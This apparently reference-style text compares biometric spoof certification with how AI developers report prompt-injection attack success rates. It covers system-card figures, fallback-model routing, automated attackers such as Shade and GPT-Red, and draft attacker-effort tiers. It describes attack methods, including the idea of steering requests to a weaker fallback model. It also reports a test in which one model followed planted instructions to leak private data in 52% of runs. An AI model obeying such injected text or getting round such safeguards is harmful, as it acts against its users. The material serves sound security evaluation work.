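Certification does exclude products that fail against well-known fakes, which matters because many do. Ngan and colleagues found that only a small percentage of the algorithms they tested had notable detection abilities. A face product that had trouble with printed photographs would be unlikely to pass a FIDO test, so an attacker who can only follow a published recipe would need a better one to fool a certified product.

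ISO/IEC suggest that a laboratory without a model of the attacker's skill can assume the worst and test with the best fakes it can make. The detection rate it measures is then a minimum for that set of fakes, because a less skilled attacker using the same recipes should do no better. The minimum holds only until someone finds a better way to make or present one of those fakes.

Comparisons are safest within one test. All 82 algorithms in NIST's evaluation classified the same images with the same limit on false alarms, so the difference between missing 13% and 59% of type 4 attacks comes from the algorithms, not the laboratory. FIDO certificates are harder to compare, even at the same level, because laboratories tailor four of the 14 species to each product. Tailoring makes the test better at finding weaknesses, but two products with the same measured rate may have faced different attacks.

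A certification programme could have both advantages by adding a fixed set of secret fakes to the tailored ones. NIST has shown that the fakes can be kept secret even when the methods are public. The programme would have to replace the secret set regularly as manufacturers worked out what was in it, and results from before and after each change would not be directly comparable. Sending some products to a second laboratory would also show how much the rate depends on the tester, which a single certificate cannot show.

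## How are prompt injection success rates reported today?

Most published success rates for prompt injection come from AI developers' own system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The developers choose their own tests and decide which results to publish, whereas a phone maker that wants a FIDO certificate has to meet FIDO's test plan.

For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, gives detailed attack success rates (ASRs) for several kinds of work, with and without extra safeguards. Anthropic announced newer models in November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

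### One model, four tests

Each test consists of scenarios. Each scenario has a task for the agent, planted text that the agent encounters during the task, and a harmful goal for the attacker.

| Test of Fable 5.1 | Attempts | Succeeded without injection safeguards | Succeeded with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, first attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 9.26%, in 31 scenarios | 2.05%, in 18 scenarios |
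| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 in each of 40 scenarios | 56.87%, in 38 scenarios | 12.80%, in 36 scenarios |
| Computer use | 200 in each of 14 scenarios | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios | 0.07%, in 2 scenarios |
| Web browsing | 10 in each of 110 scenarios | 2.64%, in 10 scenarios | 0% |

So the ASR of this model can be 0%, 57% or several values in between. Part of the difference comes from the surface, the kind of environment the agent works in. A coding agent encounters planted text in the output of its tools, while an agent in the computer-use test operates a graphical interface.

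In the browsing test, the agent always encounters the attack, and a program checks whether the attack achieved its goal. The 2.64% is therefore the success rate among attacks the agent has read. A real attacker also has to get the agent to open the page containing the attack, so the share of malicious pages that ever do harm should be lower.

The safeguards have two layers. Probes check what a tool returns, such as the text of a web page, and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction before the model acts on it. Auto mode, which Anthropic turned on for the browsing test, adds a second classifier that blocks potentially dangerous actions. An attack has to get past both layers, much as a fake finger has to pass both presentation attack detection (PAD) and the biometric comparison.

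The 0% success rate for browsing with auto mode comes from 1,100 attempts. If they were independent, the rule of three would put the true rate below about 0.3%. But the test made ten attempts at each of 110 scenarios, and if all ten attempts in a scenario tend to end the same way, the bound is closer to 3%. Anthropic developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and then replayed them against newer ones, so an attacker who practised against auto mode itself might do better.

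### A stronger attacker changes the ranking

The two coding tests use the same 40 scenarios and number of attempts, and differ only in the attacker. Both attackers are versions of Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them. Shade combines search, human ideas and reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that rewards success. Gray Swan trains it on older Claude models in the same scenarios as the test, then uses it unchanged against newer ones. The stronger version trained for longer and on more varied attacks.

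| Model, reasoning before it acts | First attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 19.47% | 15.76% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |

Opus 5 looks more than three times as robust as Fable 5.1 against the first attacker, but it is the weakest of the four models against the stronger one. The probes stop four-fifths of the attacks that work on Opus 5 but only about a fifth of those that work on Sonnet 5. Fable 5.1 has the lowest attack success rate with probes on, so the best choice depends on the attacker and on whether the buyer uses the probes.

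Anthropic describes the stronger attacker as a stress test, not a forecast. It has practised on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each, while a real attacker doesn't know the target's exact set-up and risks discovery with every failure. These are fair reasons for caution about the 57%. But the attacker is also weaker than a real one in an important way, because it trained on older models. Anyone can buy access to Fable 5.1, so a patient attacker can practise on the model itself, just as FIDO assumes attackers can buy the phone they want to fool.

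A success rate of zero in one test may not mean that a model is safe from prompt injection in coding. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had resisted all 200 attempts in a constrained coding environment without needing safeguards. The models and tests differ, but in September's table the stronger Shade attacker beat Opus 5, a later model, in all 40 scenarios.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are attempts by users to make a model break its own rules. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences. Nasr and colleagues tuned their attacks to each defence, using automated search, reinforcement learning and human attackers, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. The original tests had mostly measured how well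 the defences stopped attacks that were not designed to beat them.

This is a worse version of the "golden fake" problem from biometrics. An adaptive attacker changes the text after each failure with almost no effort, while a laboratory's fakes don't improve during the test.

### Which model did the attacker reach?

If a safety classifier detects risky cybersecurity content when someone uses Fable 5.1, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic included these fallbacks in its tests for the first time in September, and was right to do so because users experience them too.

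Every successful attack in Fable 5.1's coding tests was on a request that fell back to Opus 4.8. With the first attacker, Opus 4.8 handled 95% of the requests that received a valid response, and 9.77% of the attacks on those requests succeeded. None succeeded on the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. With the stronger attacker, Opus 4.8 handled about 64% of requests, and the results imply that roughly 89% of the attacks that reached it succeeded. None succeeded on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered.

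The zeros show only that Fable 5.1 resisted the attacks that the classifier let through. The classifier diverts requests that look like hacking, and these may well include the most dangerous injections, so the zeros don't establish that Fable 5.1 alone is almost immune.

The browsing test has the same pattern. A fallback model answered in about 16% of attempts, but those attempts produced 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Attacks succeeded about 12% of the time when a fallback occurred and under 1% of the time otherwise. An attacker who knew this could try adding hacking-related text to a page so that the classifier sends the request to the weaker model, where the attack is more likely to succeed. Anthropic say they are working on how their classifiers interact.

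Configuration details can also make old figures misleading. Digital Applied (2026), an agency that reviewed Anthropic's June system card, quotes an ASR of 0.41% for Fable 5 in coding. September's figure for the same model is 9.70%. Fallbacks can't fully explain the difference, because Opus 4.8 itself scored only 2.09% in the June card, so the tests must have differed in other ways too.

Gray Swan also found an error in the tests behind earlier cards. Runs labelled "without thinking" had let Claude 5 models reason before acting, because a default setting had changed. In the corrected computer-use test, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.18% of the time with thinking and 3.57% without it. A certificate for a fingerprint reader names the product and version because results can depend on the exact configuration tested. An ASR needs at least as much detail, because someone can change an agent's behaviour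 without changing the model.

### Attacks chosen because they transfer

Developers run their own tests with different scenarios and attackers, so their results can't be compared. Gray Swan's Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark comes closer to a common test. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants the text in something the agent reads instead of typing it to the agent.

The attacks come from public competitions such as the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, which Dziemian and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* In that competition, 464 red teamers (people who attack a system to expose its weaknesses) made over 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

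Gray Swan turns such competitions into a benchmark as follows:

1. It collects the attacks that red teamers submitted and removes duplicates.
2. It keeps those that transfer well, meaning that they work against several models. The version in Anthropic's September card has 1,804 attacks.
3. It sorts them into 37 scenarios covering coding, computer use and other tools. The goals are harmful and hard to undo, such as stealing private data, destroying files or sending money.
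4. It runs the attacks against new models and estimates the chance that at least one of 1, 10 or 15 attempts succeeds.

Choosing attacks that transfer makes the benchmark harder than a random sample of the competition's attempts, most of which failed. It also makes the comparison fairer, because an attack that a red teamer designed around one model's quirks usually works best on that model. Anthropic therefore reports results only for models that were not targets in the competitions.

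This makes models comparable, but every model in the results faces attacks that people developed against other targets. The benchmark measures how well a new model resists portable, ready-made attacks, which is useful because criminals who copy attacks from the internet will use those. It is a weaker measure of how well the model would resist an attacker willing to spend a week on it. A biometric laboratory avoids this gap in part by designing some of its fakes for the product it is testing.

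On the benchmark, attackers had an estimated 1.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% against Opus 5 and 6.5% against Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, the chance was 4.1% in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% with other tools. The Shade tests rank these surfaces in the opposite order, with coding by far the weakest. The most likely reason is that Shade had trained on its coding scenarios, while the benchmark's attacks are fixed.

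The scores have also fallen quickly. In June, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5, which is Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, had the best result yet on the benchmark. By September, Fable 5.1's rate was less than a fifth of Fable 5's. But Gray Swan keeps adding attacks, and 670 of the 1,804 attacks in that report were new, so scores are comparable only within one edition.

### What OpenAI and Google's models score

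OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days after Anthropic's, reports results on almost the same edition of the benchmark, with 1,810 attacks. The estimated chance of a successful attack within 15 attempts was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models from other developers in Anthropic's comparison, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest rate, at 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

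| Model | Success within 15 attempts | Safeguards during the test |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0% | General safety classifiers, none specific to injection |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% | Safeguards on |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 9.2% | Whatever the public service includes |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% | Not stated for this model |

The difference in safeguards probably favours OpenAI, if it favours either company, so Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra looks real. The small gap between GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.7 Flash could easily come from differences in test conditions.

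OpenAI's own test gives a much more favorable result. It uses GPT-Red, an automated attacker, and reports a "defender success rate", the share of attacks that fail. For indirect injection, this rate rose from 96.23% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% with GPT-6 Astra, so the ASR fell from 3.77% to 0.21%. For attacks in which the user tries to override higher-priority instructions, the defender success rate was 99.99%.

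OpenAI also use GPT-Red to train their models against injection, so a high score may partly mean that GPT-6 Astra has learned to resist GPT-Red in particular. Biometric laboratories have a similar problem when they send a manufacturer the recipes for their fakes before the test. For jailbreaks, OpenAI addressed this problem by taking half the test prompts from an attacker not used in training. They don't describe doing the same for prompt injection.

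Before GPT-6 Astra, TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reported a similar split for GPT-5.6. Attacks made directly in the chat rarely succeeded, while those delivered through tools and outside content succeeded more often. A developer could therefore report an impressively low average success rate by including enough direct attacks.

OpenAI reports one of its more striking prompt injection results under alignment, so a reader who wants a product's full record has to look beyond the prompt injection section. In the test, an agent with a browsing task but no internet connection finds a simulated message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI revised the test repeatedly to provoke bad behaviour, so 52% isn't a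 typical rate. The result still counts as prompt injection by the usual definition, because planted text made the agent act against the user's interests.

Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes running adaptive attacks continuously against successive versions of Gemini. The security company PromptArmor says its *FrontierBreach* benchmark, which uses long office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending trades, is the only one it knows of with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor advertises high success rates because it sells protection, just as developers prefer low ones because they sell models. If this claim is right, Gemini 4 Carbon can still be fooled even though it resists every attack in the other benchmarks PromptArmor knows of.

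### What repetition does to a rate

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success is

Success within k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If a phone accepts 7% of fakes, the chance that at least one of five tries succeeds is 1 − 0.93⁵, or about 30%. The next table applies this formula to the Gray Swan results and compares the answers with Anthropic's reported figures.

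| Model | 1 attempt, reported | 10 attempts, if independent | 10 attempts, reported | 15 attempts, if independent | 15 attempts, reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 0.7% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.9% | 3.6% | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 5.8% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 6.5% |

The reported figures are all lower than the formula predicts. For Fable 5.1, rounding explains the gap. Five of its 7,124 runs failed, or 0.07%, and using 0.07% instead of 0.1% gives almost exactly the reported 1.0%. Rounding can't explain the gap for Fable 5, because even 0.55%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.6%, would give 7.9% after 15 attempts.

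The main reason is that some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an agent is tested in ten scenarios, and attacks succeed 70% of the time in one and never in the other nine. The average is 7%, the same as for the phone. After five attempts at each scenario, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the weak one and failed in the rest, so the average rises only to about 10% instead of 30%. More attempts can't raise it above 10%.

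With a separate rate for each of m scenarios, the formula becomes

Success within k attempts = [(1 − (1 − p₁)ᵏ) + … + (1 − (1 − pₘ)ᵏ)] ÷ m

This figure is never higher than the one for independent attempts at the average rate. The two figures are close when every scenario's rate is low and differ more when a few scenarios have high rates.

Opus 4.6 is an extreme real case. VentureBeat reported that attacks on it through a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would reach 79% after eight tries. In the actual test, the success rate reached 78.6% after 200 attempts, or 57.1% with safeguards. These percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14, and Anthropic's current computer-use test has 14 scenarios. If the test had 14 scenarios then too, all 200 attempts failed in three of them even without safeguards.

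The average can also hide where the weakness lies. In September's computer-use test, two of 2,800 attacks succeeded against Fable 5.1 and five of 2,800 against Opus 5. Anthropic rightly say that such a small difference could be noise. But the two successes against Fable 5.1 were in different scenarios, while all five against Opus 5 were in the same one. A developer can investigate that scenario, and a user whose work resembles it should worry more than Opus 5's 0.18% average suggests. Reports should therefore give the number of scenarios with at least one success alongside the ASR.

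The formula also gives a minimum success rate for single attempts. Attacks on GPT-6 Astra succeeded 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts. Differences in difficulty between scenarios can only lower the rate over several attempts, so a single attempt must succeed at least 0.6% of the time on average, nearly three times the 0.21% in OpenAI's own test. The scenarios differ, but the comparison supports the suspicion that GPT-6 Astra resists OpenAI's attacker better than it resists outside attackers.

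All these figures count repeated attempts in the same scenario, but an attacker can also send one email to a thousand people. If each copy has a 0.1% chance of success, the attacker can expect one success, whether or not the outcomes are independent. If the copies tend to succeed or fail together, most such emails will fail against every agent and a few will succeed against many. An attacker who wants to unlock stolen phones has to make a fake for each victim, which gives phone owners some protection that users of agents lack.

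### How the cards compare with an ISO-style report

The information specified in the ISO/IEC standard for biometrics includes much of what the system cards contain, along with things they leave out. The closest equivalent to "species" for prompt injection is a method of attack, such as hidden text that imitates a message from the user.

| What an ISO-style report would contain | Anthropic, Fable 5.1 | OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra |
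|---|---|---|
| Exact product and configuration | Mostly: model version, thinking setting, safeguards and fallbacks | Partly: a version with safeguards on, which the prompt injection section doesn't describe |
| Number of attacks | Yes | Yes for Gray Swan's benchmark; not stated for its own test |
| A separate rate for each method of attack | No: rates by surface | No: rates for direct and indirect attacks |
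| The rate for the most successful method | No, but the number of scenarios with a success | No |
| The effort behind the attacks | Partly: number of attempts and type of attacker | Partly: number of attempts and type of attacker |
| Error rate of the detector alone | No | No |
| Success rate against the whole system | Yes, with and without injection safeguards | Yes, on Gray Swan's benchmark |
| Share of attacks with no usable response | No | No |
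| Share of legitimate work blocked by injection safeguards | No | No |

Anthropic's cards are more informative than a FIDO certificate in some respects. Buyers of a certified fingerprint reader may learn only its level and the limit it met, while Anthropic publishes the measured rates, including some embarrassing ones. It also reports results for the stronger Shade attacker, which it could have left out.

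The omission in the last row is the most serious. An agent that refuses to read anything has an ASR of zero, just as a phone that never unlocks has a spoof acceptance rate of zero. No attack in the browsing test succeeded with auto mode, which is excellent if auto mode rarely interferes with legitimate tasks, but much less impressive if it often does. OpenAI write that their training strengthens resistance while preserving the ability to complete legitimate tasks, but the prompt injection results include no figure for how well that ability is preserved.

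Some numbers in the cards look like this rate but measure something else. Anthropic report that Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, helped with 98.4% of permitted but sensitive cybersecurity requests. That test measures whether the model refuses its own user, and it ran without the production safeguards. The 23% fallback rate on Gray Swan's benchmark is also a different measure, because every run contained an attack.

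The missing false-alarm rate matters more when a task involves repeated checks, because false alarms accumulate too. Suppose a probe wrongly blocks only 1% of harmless tool results, and a long task involves 50 of them. If the errors are independent, the probe will interrupt 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%, of such tasks. A false-alarm rate that looks negligible per tool result could therefore still make the product so unbearable that users switch the protection off.

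Developers could use existing tests to measure how many honest tasks auto mode stops. Anthropic's browsing test, for example, has 110 environments with planted attacks. Developers could remove the attacks and run the same tasks with auto mode on and off. They would have to measure the attack success rate and the share of honest tasks stopped at the same settings, as FIDO requires for phones.

Reporting a separate rate for each attack method would take more work, because someone has to decide which differently worded texts count as the same method. Gray Swan's benchmark would be a natural place to start, since it contains 1,804 attacks that work on more than one model. As with System 1 above, an average over all these attacks could hide one method that nearly always succeeds.

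## Can attackers on AI agents be sorted into comparable effort levels?

Developers describe the attackers in their system cards only loosely. Anthropic calls one version of Shade stronger than the other, for example, but a reader can't tell whether a hobbyist could match either. A biometric laboratory would grade an attack by the time, skill and equipment it needs. Several groups have tried to grade attacks on language models in a similar way.

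### Published grading schemes

Security teams score ordinary software flaws with general systems such as CVSS, which rates how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it can do. These systems fit language models poorly. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, applied CVSS and three similar systems to 56 attacks and found that the scores hardly differed between types of attack.

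*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) came closer to the biometric approach by adapting ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars, to attacks on Google's Gemini assistants. The attacker sends the victim an email, calendar invitation or shared document containing planted instructions, which the assistant reads when the victim asks about, say, the week's meetings. The 14 attack scenarios ranged from spam to opening a window in a smart home. Google added defences after the researchers reported the attacks.

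Nassi and colleagues scored six factors from 0 (hardest for the attacker) to 3 (easiest) and took the average. Nearly all the attacks had the same scores:

| Factor | What the attack needed | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | A laptop | 3 |
| Expertise | A proficient person, such as a computing graduate | 2 |
| Window of opportunity | Any time | 3 |
| Knowledge | The victim's email address | 2 |
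| Preparation | Less than a day | 3 |
| Action by the victim | A routine request to the assistant | 2 |
| **Average** | | **2.5** |

An average of 2.4 or more means "very likely". Only phishing scored lower, at about 2.2, because the victim also has to hand over personal details. The scores show that these attacks took little effort in 2025, but they barely distinguish one attack from another. The scale might be more useful for attacks that still work after Google's changes, since those presumably take more effort.

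The World Digital Technology Academy's standard *Large Language Model Security Testing Method* (2024) sorts attacks into four levels by what the attacker knows. Level 1 uses many variations of ordinary questions. Level 2 uses general knowledge of attack tricks, Level 3 also uses the model's replies, and Level 4 uses the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The standard then combines the success rates into one weighted average. In its example for a model with secret weights, Levels 1 and 2 count for 40% each and Level 3 for 20%.

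This average hides how much effort a successful attack takes. Suppose a model resists every attack at Levels 1 and 2 but fails against 90% of Level 3 attacks. Its overall attack success rate (ASR) is 18%, so it scores 82 out of 100, which the standard calls "Good". Yet anyone who can read the model's replies and adjust an attack would defeat it nine times in ten. Reporting a separate rate for each level would show this weakness.

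*Securing Educational LLMs* (2025) rates an attack's sophistication as low if it takes one simple step, medium if it takes several, and high if it needs specialised tools or inside knowledge. These ratings describe the finished attack better than the work behind it. A single-sentence attack could be rated low even if an automated attacker needed thousands of tries to find it.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures attacker effort directly, rather than fixing it and counting successes. It times how long an expert takes to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that overrides a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart. The time rose from minutes to several hours, according to Computer Weekly. AISI found weaknesses in every system it tested,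 so reporting only whether each model could be broken would have hidden this difference. The same measure would suit prompt injection, although one expert's lucky guess could change the result considerably.

### Translating the biometric factors

Each factor in the biometric schemes has a reasonable counterpart in prompt injection:

| Factor | Biometric attack | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Days spent making a working fake | Hours of human work, plus the computing budget |
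| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert | Novice, practitioner, specialist or automated attacker |
| Knowledge of the product | How the reader detects fakes | The model, its defences and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) |
| Access to the product | Whether the attacker can buy one to practise on | Number of queries, and what the attacker learns from each |
| Equipment | Moulds, printers, masks | Attack software, computing hardware or model weights |
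| Access to the victim's feature | A photograph or fingerprint | A place to plant text that the victim's agent will read |

The last factor usually adds little effort. An attacker may need only an email address, and anyone can publish a web page. Planting text in a company's internal files is harder.

A measure of attacker knowledge has to include whether the attacker knows what the user has asked the agent to do, which has no close biometric equivalent. A face unlock always does the same job, but an email assistant may summarise a report and then book a flight. An attacker who knows the request can make the planted text look like a natural part of the task. Many laboratory tests give attackers this advantage, which few real attackers have.

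Access and equipment also overlap. Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the model's weights, attackers who see the probabilities it assigns to possible outputs, and attackers who see only the finished text. If a model's weights are public, anyone with suitable hardware can be in the first group. If the model is available only as an online service, attackers can join that group only if the weights leak. The same attack method can therefore require very different effort against two products.

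### Families of attacks, and a check that they work

Biometric tests group fakes into "species" by method, but for prompt injection, "method" could mean either how the attacker found the text or how the text works on the model. Attacks are better grouped into families by how the text works, because people and programs can find the same trick in different ways. How the attacker found the text should count toward the effort grade.

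In *SoK*, Damianakis and Psounis (2026) present PIAtlas, which groups attacks into six classes by what the attacker changes while asking for the same harmful action: the instruction itself, its apparent source, its legibility, the reasons for complying, the imagined situation or the form of the answer. The classes contain 34 techniques and 131 more specific sub-techniques. A technique such as imitating a tool's output is about as specific as a species in biometric testing, such as gelatin fingers.

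Laboratories also need to check that a prompt injection attack works on an agent without defences, just as a fake finger should be able to match its owner when presentation attack detection (PAD) is off. Otherwise, an attack that is badly written, or whose goal the agent has no means of carrying out, would count as a success for the defence.

For *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built a benchmark of 21 scenarios. They first ran 50 attacks per scenario against gpt-oss-20b, a fairly small open-weight model. The attack success rate was above 70% in seven scenarios and below 20% in nine, including three where no attack succeeded. In those three, a zero success rate against a stronger model means little until someone shows that an attack can succeed.

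An agent's defences are harder to remove than PAD is to switch off, because developers train resistance into the model itself. A laboratory could use an older or weaker model for the check, but this might discard good attacks. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against models other than the original target, only 11.8% of trials succeeded. For attacks tailored to one product, the laboratory should therefore use the same model with its separate safeguards off, and accept a weaker check.

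### Three draft tiers

The following tiers are an illustration made for this reference, not a published standard. The limits apply separately to each harmful goal the attacker pursues.

| | Copied | Practised | Custom-built |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human work | Up to an hour | Up to a week | More than a week |
| Computing and query costs | Under $1 | Up to $100 | Over $100 |
| Practice attempts on the attacker's own copy | None | Up to 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
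| Feedback from practice | None | What a user of the product can see | Also internal signals, such as a detector's scores |
| Knowledge | The product's name | Anything public | Also secret prompts or details of defences |
| Tools | Published attack texts | Public attack software or a general-purpose language model | An attack model trained for the purpose, or the target's weights |

As in FIDO's scheme, an attack that exceeds any one limit moves up a tier, and each tier includes the attacks from the tiers below it. After practising, the laboratory would stop changing the attacks and measure how often they succeed in fresh runs, with the same number of final attempts for every tier. This follows Android's method, which separates looking for the best position for a fake from measuring how often it works.

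The $100 limit is arbitrary, but some automated attacks cost far less. *T-MAP* (2026) reports that its search for attacks on agents cost under $5 in most of its single-server test environments and $13.67 in the most expensive.

*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports results for two tiers on the same open-weight model, Qwen3.6-35B. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark with tasks in banking, travel and office work. The benchmark's ready-made attack, which belongs in the Copied tier, succeeded in 10.4% of scenarios. The paper's automated attacker, also called AutoPI, used a general-purpose model to write an injection for each sub-technique and rewrite those that failed. With up to 529 attempts per scenario, it succeeded in more than 70%.

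AutoPI roughly fits the Practised tier because it needs no training and little computing. At the reported average of 0.6 GPU-seconds per attempt, 529 attempts take just over five minutes on one GPU. However, AutoPI has access to the user's request, which the tier doesn't allow. Even so, a buyer who saw only the 10.4% figure would badly underestimate what an attacker could do in an afternoon.

Other tests are easy to place. Replaying Gray Swan's fixed attacks belongs in the Copied tier, as long as criminals can get the same texts. *Adaptive Adversaries* gives a general-purpose model 15 tries and lets it read the target's replies, so that attacker belongs in the Practised tier. Shade and OpenAI's GPT-Red, both trained specifically to attack, belong in the Custom-built tier.

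### When skill turns into software

The biometric scale assumes that skill belongs to a person and takes time to acquire. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes an attacker whose skill is entirely in software. OpenAI trained it by self-play, in which attacker and defenders improve together:

1. OpenAI creates scenarios that specify what the attacker controls, such as the body of an email or part of a file, and what counts as success.
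2. GPT-Red writes an injection, observes the response and tries again.
3. GPT-Red earns a reward when an attack works. The defenders, a varied group of language models, earn one for resisting it and completing the user's task.
4. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find stronger and more varied attacks.

OpenAI then tested GPT-Red on a copy of the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, the competition that supplied attacks for Gray Swan's benchmark. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red found a successful attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. The announcement doesn't give the time or number of attempts for either, so the gap may partly reflect more time or attempts rather than more skill.

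Nine months earlier, Nasr and colleagues had found the reverse. On a selected set of scenarios and defences, their automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in their human competition collectively succeeded every time. The two studies used different targets and automated attackers, but a scale that permanently ranked human experts above automated attackers would already be out of date.

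OpenAI has not shared GPT-Red, but others are building similar tools. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open-weight model to attack OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models. Two earlier training methods had failed completely because the untrained attacker never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from. Yin and colleagues instead started with an easier target and moved to harder ones. Within ten attempts, the resulting attacker succeeded in 93.8% of test cases against GPT-5.6 Luna and 45.0% against GPT-5.6 Terra. It also worked on six models it had never trained against, including GPT-6 Luna (47.3%).

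Creating such an attacker takes specialists but running it doesn't, so a grade for expertise is of little use once the software is available. The best solution is to define tiers by budget, as the draft mostly does, and count whatever a new attacker would have to spend. *LLM in the Middle* (2025) makes the related argument that existing exploits and language models may remove the need to consider attackers' knowledge, and that the resources an attack requires may matter more.

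Defining effort levels by budget also has problems. Yin and colleagues also trained two attackers in two stages, with GPT-5.6 Luna used in the second stage for both. The attacker that started on GPT-5 nano succeeded in 87.5% of cases, compared with 1.4% for the one that started on GPT-4o mini. A laboratory could spend the full budget for a tier on a badly trained attacker and wrongly conclude that a weak product is strong. The rules would have to specify a minimum set of attack methods as well as a budget.

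Prices also distort the comparison. In *T-MAP*, the cost of running the target ranged from $1.47 for GPT-OSS-120B to $20.51 for Claude Opus 4.6, mainly because the models' prices differ. If the tiers limited only spending, the more expensive model would face fewer attempts and look more secure, so the draft tiers also limit the number of attempts.

Nasr and colleagues object to any limit on an attacker's computing power. They want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break, and argue that a defence that can be broken with a day of computing on a GPU cluster isn't secure in the cryptographic sense. That is a good reason not to call a product secure just because it passed a low tier. But someone choosing between two imperfect agents still benefits from knowing that one fails against copied attack text and the other only against a trained attacker.

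Any budget also needs a date, because better software lets the same money buy a stronger attack. The FIDO Alliance publishes revisions of its tests as numbered editions, and in September 2021 it raised the number of Level B species from six to eight. Prompt injection tiers would probably need new editions at least every few months. For example, Yin and colleagues' attacker could move from Custom-built to Practised as soon as someone released a trained copy.

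### Finding an attack and copying it

Publishing an attack on an AI agent can quickly remove most of its difficulty, as with biometric attacks. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) describes the same problem in cars, where publication can change an attack's score by up to 16 points. An attack with 25 points, in the hardest of four bands, could therefore fall to 9, in the easiest.

Prompt injection is an even stronger case, because anyone can copy the text in seconds without special equipment.

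The cost of finding an attack also depends on how many times the attacker will use the method. *PISmith* (2026) compares automated attackers by the number of queries they send to the target. Its own attacker needs 15,000 queries for training and then ten for each case. PAIR, a method that rewrites failed attacks without any training, averages 43.8 queries per case. If both work equally well, training saves queries only after about 444 cases:

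15,000 ÷ (43.8 − 10) ≈ 444

An attacker with one victim would choose PAIR, while an attacker with thousands of victims would train a model or use someone else's, so a single figure for effort per attack can't describe both.

Copied attacks don't always work, though. Jain and colleagues replayed the inputs from 62 successful attacks three times against each of three models. The inputs succeeded in 67.2% of trials against the model they were developed on and 11.8% against the others. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 worked against Gemini 2.5 Pro in 26 of 36 trials, but those developed on Gemini worked against GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114.

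The sensible response is to grade the effort of finding an attack separately from the effort of copying it, as Common Criteria does with identification and exploitation. A laboratory might report that an attack took Custom-built effort to find, but that anyone with the text could make it work in two out of three tries. The high grade would apply only while the text stayed secret. If the text became public, the laboratory could move the attack to the Copied tier without repeating the search.

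### Learning from failed attempts

An attacker with access to a product can both make repeated attempts and learn from each failure. The main experiment in *Adaptive Adversaries* shows how much this learning can matter. Jain and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as both attackers and defenders, in every combination. The attacker wrote an input, read the defender's reply and the result, and tried again up to 15 times. The defender had no memory of earlier attempts.

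| Defender | ASR after 1 attempt | ASR within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Each rate comes from 315 contests. An abstract of the same work for ICML, a machine learning conference, gives a range of 8.3% to 19.0% for 15 attempts, figures that Jain and colleagues later revised.

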